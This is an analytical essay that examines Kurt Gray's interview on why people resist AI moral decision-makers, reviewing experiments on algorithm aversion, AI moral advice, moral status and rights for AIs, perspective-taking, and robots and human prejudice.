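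People were more willing to involve the machine when a human stayed in charge. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's operation, 4 picked HealthComp, 32 picked Dr. Jones, and 64 picked Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp. This result fits Gray's argument, since the doctor can care about the child while the machine does the calculation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people want someone to catch the machine's mistakes.

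Skill also mattered, but only when people could compare the two. In one experiment, 201 participants chose between Dr. Jones and a machine called HealthComp. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. Gray recalls this pattern in the interview, saying that nobody wants to die, so people take the AI if the doctor is clearly worse but want the human if both are equally good.

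In a second version, 482 people each rated one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, after reading that doctors average 75%. This time the higher success rate made no significant difference, and the machine again scored lower overall (2.49 against 2.94). Bigman and Gray take this as a sign of how persistent the aversion is. They note that people rated an average doctor above an expert machine, though the difference fell just short of significance. But a 95% success rate did not help Dr. Jones either. People seem to have paid little attention to the success rate when they judged a decider alone, so the result is weak evidence that they are especially reluctant to credit machines with skill.

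Gray's argument is about moral decisions, but Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with other kinds, and they acknowledge that the aversion might extend beyond morality. Unlike the patient in Gray's story, the participants were judging decisions about strangers.

### The hospital beds

On its page for the episode, the Sentience Institute asks why people would "rather give up hundreds of hospital beds than let AI make moral decisions". When Dello-Iacovo asked about this result, Gray described a study in which a hospital could have human doctors or an AI that cost nothing to run once bought. The savings would pay for more beds, and the study tested how many extra beds would persuade people to accept the AI. He put the break-even point at "something like 50", but said he should look at the data. A few people accepted the AI for a single bed, and some refused it even for a thousand.

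Gray said that the study "didn't really make it into the paper", so it is almost certainly the additional medical study that Bigman and Gray leave to their online supplement. They call its results "somewhat ambiguous" and say that they included it to avoid leaving an unclear result unpublished. The article gives no number of beds, and its one-sentence summary of the study is garbled. It says that people often chose the machine "despite the cost-saving benefits" of doing so, which makes sense only if they often chose the human.

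The claim of hundreds of beds therefore applies at most to the most reluctant people, and Gray gave the figure of 50 from memory. Even 50 would be a lot, as Gray points out, since some small hospitals have fewer beds. But people who refused at any number may have been rejecting the question, and people may have found it hard to judge how many lives an extra bed would save. The surgery experiments are better evidence because each option came with a stated success rate or a clear role for the doctor.

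### Other explanations

Several of the reasons that *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews for resisting machines do not depend on whether machines can feel. One is that patients think a machine will miss what is particular about their case. They turn to human doctors without asking how well human doctors account for such particulars. This fits Gray's patient in the gown, who might want sympathy, or might want proof that someone has noticed what is different about them. It also fits the role of agency in the 2018 results, because a decision-maker that cannot think things through is unlikely to handle an unusual case well. Bigman and Gray could have separated this explanation from the one based on feeling by describing a machine that could not feel but did tailor its decision to the child.

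According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people also overestimate how well they understand human doctors' reasoning, which makes machines seem unusually opaque by comparison. And they hold machines to a high standard. A representative sample of Germans thought human experts would be wrong 20% to 30% of the time when predicting loan defaults or reoffending, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. This standard could explain why people doubt a machine with no stated record. It is a weaker explanation for why a 95% success rate did not help HealthComp when people judged it alone, because a 5% error rate would have met that standard.

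Resistance also depends on the human alternative. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021), which Gray co-wrote, found that people favour algorithms more when inequality seems threatening. Bonnefon and colleagues cite similar work suggesting that groups who expect biased treatment from humans may be the least averse to machines. *Autonomous technology as a compelling alternative to humans* (Rolison and colleagues, 2024) examined how people compare computer programs with staff who set priorities among patients. People credited the staff with more agency and emotional experience, but thought the programs more capable of deciding without bias or error. Gray's argument needs to allow for this, because feelings can make a decision-maker partial as well as kind. Someone who has faced prejudice from officials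 may reasonably prefer an indifferent machine to a person whose feelings favour somebody else.

Bonnefon and colleagues also describe an argument for machines that reverses Gray's. Deciding who lives and who dies can cause lasting distress, so it may be good to leave such choices to something that cannot suffer. This argument is about what people should want, so it doesn't contradict Gray's account of what they do want.

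The North American samples also limit the 2018 findings. Bigman and Gray suggested that people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, might be more accepting. Yam, Tan and colleagues, including Gray, write in *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* (2023) that aversion to machines appears to depend on culture.

### Moral advice from language models

More recent research has mostly studied machines that give moral advice rather than make decisions. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants in all and found that people were averse to AI advisers on moral questions. People expected these advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to pursue the best overall result even when this harms an individual, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. Shryock (2025), in *People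 are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, a trade report apparently about the same research, writes that people favoured human advisers even when the advice was identical. If so, disagreement with the advice can't fully explain the aversion, though people may still worry about what a utilitarian adviser would recommend next time.

Gray's own lab has reported a result more favourable to machines, in a 2025 paper by Dillion and colleagues titled *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The two findings are compatible, since people can think advice is excellent and still prefer to get it from a human. But the result raises a problem for the claim that moral competence seems to require feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a survey of 975 people, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a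 rock. If people see that little feeling in language models and still rate their moral advice level with an ethicist's, they must be judging moral expertise largely by something else, such as the quality of the reasoning. Gray's premise might then apply to the decision-maker but not to the source of the advice.

There is no clear sign that the aversion has weakened. The 2025 studies were about advice, which most people in the 2018 surgery experiment already accepted as long as a doctor made the decision. People still preferred human advisers when the advice was the same, which suggests that at least part of the aversion remained in early 2025. Favourable ratings of a language model's advice show that people will credit AI with moral skill, but not that they would let it decide on a child's operation. To measure a change, researchers would have to ask the 2018 questions again, preferably about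 both the fictional HealthComp and the AI systems people now use.

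## Whether AI should count morally, and at what cost

Gray doubted that any AI of 2022 could be wronged, which is a separate question from whether people should let machines make moral decisions. In the Sentience Institute interview, he said he didn't think OpenAI's language model GPT-3 or its image generator DALL-E could feel, and he didn't know what would change his mind. He granted that GPT-3 could write beautifully and DALL-E could paint, abilities he associates with humans, who can feel. Chatbots sometimes seemed fairly human to him, but he wasn't ready to let them vote, marry or choose where to work. He called writing AI rights into law "a little premature" but thought it might make sense one day. He said robots would deserve moral rights if they ever convinced him that they were "fully human".

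Taken literally, that standard is stricter than Gray's own theory, which ties protection to perceived feeling. A dog will never convince anyone that it is human, yet Gray speaks of the horrors of factory farming. The remark makes more sense as a sufficient condition, meaning that being fully human would be enough for moral rights, but something less might be enough too. Gray also links the spread of human rights to feeling. He says societies once reserved rights for rich white landowners and extended them after recognising that other people "can feel as we feel".

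Gray's examples of rights make the standard for moral consideration seem higher than it needs to be. Voting, marrying and choosing a job are rights for beings that plan their lives. An animal has no use for them but can still have a claim not to be hurt, and the same would be true of a machine that could suffer.

Dello-Iacovo also asks about substratism, discrimination against a sentient being because of the material its mind runs on. Gray thinks a silicon mind may be possible, but he is so struck by the complexity of a single neuron that he wonders whether it is "fair to be prejudiced against silicon". He is treating the material as evidence about whether a machine can feel, which is not substratism in Dello-Iacovo's sense. Substratism would mean accepting that a machine could feel and still discounting its suffering because it was made of silicon.

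### Why perception cannot settle the question

Gray expects any decision to grant rights to AI to depend partly on how people perceive AI. This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't establish which machines deserve rights. People have often been wrong about the minds of other humans, so a survey in which they see no feeling in a robot doesn't show that it has none. Surveys also can't settle whether it is possible to wrong something that feels nothing, because that is a question of ethics.

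AI companies can also shape the evidence about whether their products are conscious. In Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI*, the philosopher contrasts ChatGPT, which at the time usually denied being conscious, with the companion app Replika, which told him that it was conscious and missed him. He suspects that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to deny being conscious. A company has reason to make a tool seem unfeeling and a companion seem to have feelings, whether or not either does. Schwitzgebel therefore wants companies to design AI so that users' emotional reactions fit its real moral status. In a 2023 survey that Dello-Iacovo cites in that episode, 19.8% of Americans thought some AI was already sentient, and 10.5% thought ChatGPT was.

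### Rights for machines that feel nothing

Dello-Iacovo describes to Gray an argument, which he attributes to the philosopher David Gunkel, for giving robots rights even if they aren't sentient. Treating machines badly may make people treat humans or animals badly, so the law might protect machines for our sake. The law already grants rights to corporations and rivers without assuming that they can feel.

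Gray's answer is "maybe". He recalls the classic experiment in which children watched an adult punch an inflatable Bobo doll and then attacked it themselves. He doesn't want his own children to be rude to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, mainly because he doesn't want them to be rude at all, but he sees no need yet to change the law. The distinction is reasonable, because a parent can insist on good manners without giving Alexa any rights. The doll experiment, as he describes it, is limited support for the argument that cruelty spreads from machines to living beings, because the children copied violence against the same doll.

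In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), published five weeks later, Gunkel credits this argument to the researcher Kate Darling, who adapted it from Kant. Kant thought that people had no direct duties to animals but corrupted their own character by hurting them. Gunkel makes a different argument, that moral status depends on how a thing relates to us. He comes from environmental ethics, where people can have responsibilities to a mountain or a waterway that feels nothing. He accepts that current machines have no interests of their own.

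He also uses "rights" in a more modest sense than Gray does. He says twelve American states have given delivery robots the rights of a pedestrian to settle who may use a crosswalk. Gray's objection to letting chatbots vote or marry doesn't apply to a rule like that. But the rule is meant to manage traffic, so it does little to show that anyone can wrong a robot.

### What makes harming an AI seem wrong

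If moral typecasting applies to machines, people who see robots mainly as agents should find it hard to see them as victims. A robot known for good deeds might receive even less sympathy. Gray doesn't draw this conclusion in the interview, but it follows from his theory. Typecasting seems to require a moral deed, so the clearest test is whether people care less about an AI that acts morally.

The best evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and asked which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of 11 features, and the level of each feature varied at random, usually between "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The table shows how much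 each feature raised an AI's chance of being chosen.

| Feature of the AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body rather than none | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Exists for companionship rather than entertainment | 12 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
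| Uses human language | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Is highly rather than somewhat intelligent | 8 |

Moral judgement had the largest effect, though its lead over emotional expression was not statistically significant. Autonomy, language and intelligence also raised moral concern. Typecasting suggests that moral judgement should have lowered that concern. Ladak and colleagues also cite a study by Flanagan and others in which children gave more moral standing to robots they considered more responsible for their actions.

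A defender of typecasting could reply that people start out seeing very little mind in a machine, so any sign of one raises their concern. Typecasting might then appear only among machines that already seem to have full minds. This reply fits Gray and Wegner's distinction between overall mind and the balance between agency and experience, but it leaves the theory with no clear prediction about the machines in this experiment. The participants also didn't rate how much pain each AI would feel, which is what Gray and Wegner measured. Participants may have wanted to protect the moral AIs because they liked them.

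Ladak and colleagues conclude that people respond to how humanlike an AI is in general, not only to signs of feeling. The effect of a humanlike body supports this, but less firmly than they suggest. Each participant saw only seven features, so some read about an AI's body without reading about its emotions and could have inferred the emotions from the body. The weak effect of avoiding damage is also ambiguous, because a robot can steer away from a staircase without feeling anything.

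Gray's "fully human" standard resembles the way these participants chose, but that doesn't make it a good standard, because an AI without a body might suffer as much as one with a face. The experiment is also weak evidence of how much people care, because participants had to pick one AI from each pair, and those who thought it could never be wrong to harm an AI chose in much the same way as everyone else.

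### Imagining a machine's point of view

Perspective-taking means imagining what another being thinks and feels. Psychologists have used it to reduce prejudice between groups of people, and Dello-Iacovo asks whether it could do the same for AI. Gray is doubtful. When viewers pity the robot boy in the film *A.I.*, he says, they are really pitying a child. He also cites Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. People who try to answer it imagine themselves in a bat costume, eating mosquitoes, and never get close to what echolocation is like. Imagining being an AI may be even harder, since a bat is at least a mammal. Someone who tries and finds nothing familiar may decide that the AI is only a circuit board and feel free to exploit it.

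Yet when Dello-Iacovo asks at the end how to make people care about more beings, Gray recommends perspective-taking, which involves the kind of projection he has just criticised. He asks his daughter how she would feel if someone punched her, and he says people turn vegetarian after watching videos of factory farms because they project themselves into the animals' place.

The two positions are consistent if perspective-taking motivates concern but does not provide evidence of feeling. Gray lists two steps, recognising that a being suffers and then caring about it, and perspective-taking belongs to the second. A person can misunderstand almost everything about a pig's life and still be right that confinement distresses it, because there is independent evidence that pigs suffer. Without such evidence for an AI, taking its perspective could lead people to sympathise with suffering that does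 not exist.

Experiments give little reason to expect perspective taking to do much to raise moral concern for either AIs or animals. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) asked 273 Americans to read about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that worked in a grim factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Some readers were told to imagine its feelings, some were told to stay objective, and some got no instructions. Their average moral concern for emulations did not differ meaningfully, at 3.95, 4.04 and 4.05 out of 7 respectively. A similar experiment with 271 people and a farmed pig also found no significant overall effect.

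An emulation should be the easiest kind of AI to identify with, since its mind is a copy of a human one, but readers rated its story only 2.51 out of 5 for believability, compared with 4.32 for the pig's. All three groups also read the same sad story, and those without instructions already paid considerable attention to the emulation's feelings. The experiment tested whether an instruction adds anything to a story, not whether the story itself, or a video from a factory farm, changes minds.

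The researchers also measured substratism by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Perspective-taking made no significant difference here either. The scale may not isolate prejudice, since someone could agree with that statement simply because they believe artificial beings cannot feel.

Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022), in *Diversity Training With Robots*, report that perspective-taking backfired, which would support Gray's worry. They showed 55 people in Germany, mostly students, a picture of a small humanoid robot called NAO and asked them to write about a day in its life. Anxiety about robots rose slightly among the 18 told to take NAO's perspective and fell among those told to avoid stereotypes or given no further instructions. The difference between these changes narrowly missed statistical significance and was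 weaker when the analysis controlled for characteristics such as experience with robots. The groups were also small, and being nervous around robots is different from thinking it acceptable to harm them.

### Robots and prejudice between people

Gray also asks whose sentience should concern us most. He suggests that people might overcome racism by uniting against robots, though he says this is a thought experiment and not a recommendation. The idea is nearly the reverse of the argument that cruelty to machines makes people crueller to each other.

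The idea comes from *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). In one of the paper's six studies, 729 people imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, giving each between nothing and $200. The community had ten white, ten Black and ten Asian members, and for some participants it also had ten robots. Those participants paid a random 30 of the 40 members.

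Black members received an average of $4.67 less than white members without robots, and $1.29 less with robots. This reduction of about $3.37 was statistically significant. The smaller gap was not significantly different from zero, but the 95% interval runs from $3.45 less for Black members to $0.86 more, so a modest gap could remain. Gray could not remember in the interview whether the gap had disappeared. The gap for Asian members shrank from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change was not significant.

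Gray attributes the result to people noticing how different robots are and feeling closer to other humans. He calls the effect "super robust", which is too strong. Jackson and colleagues estimate a small average effect across their studies. In one study of 583 people, writing about robot workers did not reduce prejudice overall. In another, people who also had to rate a robot as a possible son- or daughter-in-law, doctor or politician rated people from other groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale, but any human might have seemed a better choice next to a robot. The treasurer study is more convincing because it compares how people treated different human groups.

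Other research links automation to more hostility towards immigrants. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found in American and European data from 1986 to 2017 that people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, participants in their research also chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants when a company was automating jobs than when it was restructuring. *Misattributed blame?* (2021) reports that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour limits on immigration.

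In the first study by Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced. The study had only 181 participants, and part of the disagreement may come from its statistical method. Before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's answers. This removes some people's tendency to be anxious about everything, but it also lowers the correlations between the remaining scores.

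The experiments are easier to reconcile, because the treasurers' robots were fellow workers that had taken nobody's job, while the company in the layoff study was replacing people with machines. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between robots as a social group and automation as an economic force. In their own data from 37 countries, prejudice rose more where automation had advanced fastest, partly because unemployment rose there. Just telling people about automation may do neither harm nor good. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports three studies by Baobao Zhang in which information about job losses did not change views on immigration.

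Even the favourable result does not depend on treating robots badly. In the instructions, robots lived and worked beside humans with relatively equal status, and the racial gap still narrowed.

### Does concern for one being reduce concern for another?

Gray supports widening the moral circle but doubts that people can extend concern to some without taking it from others. Someone who buys the dog a new sweater, for example, may walk past a homeless person who needs a meal. Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. changed millions of lives but, in Gray's view, were poor husbands and fathers. He feels the same tension when he weighs giving money to effective charities against paying for his children's college.

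These examples combine limits on money and time with a supposed limit on concern. Money and time are limited, and an hour spent on a political campaign can't be spent with family. It is less clear that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that caring about an AI must mean caring less about someone else. Gray mentions empathy fatigue among people in caring professions, but exhaustion from constant contact with suffering doesn't show that concern has a fixed total. He also cites work by Waytz showing that conservatives emphasise those closest to them while liberals' concern is more universal. That difference could reflect different priorities without any limit on total concern.

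There is some evidence that concern for different beings rises together. In the pig experiment, Ladak and colleagues also asked participants how much they cared about dogs, trees, rocks, their family and other people. The effects of perspective-taking through empathy and a sense of closeness were about a third smaller when the analysis controlled for this general concern. The researchers take this as a sign that part of what changed was concern for everything, not just for farmed animals. If people had a fixed amount of concern, those who cared more about pigs should have cared less about others. The researchers also cite findings that prejudice against animals and prejudice against human groups have common psychological roots.

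But a participant can give the highest score to every group without giving anything up. A better test would make people spend something scarce. The treasurers had a fixed budget, but the published results compare pay between human groups, so they don't show whether giving more to robots meant giving less to humans.

The sacrifices people would have to make also depend on what kind of concern they extend to AIs. Schwitzgebel sees nothing wrong with thanking a delivery robot for a burrito, but he doesn't want anyone to jump in front of a truck to save a machine that feels nothing. If a fire threatened two AIs in one room and a human in another, he says, someone who gave all three equal moral status would have to save the AIs. Gray says he would put a family with malaria ahead of an AI like the one in *Her*. That choice is easy if the AI feels nothing, but if it can suffer, its suffering would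 also count, though the family may still come first.
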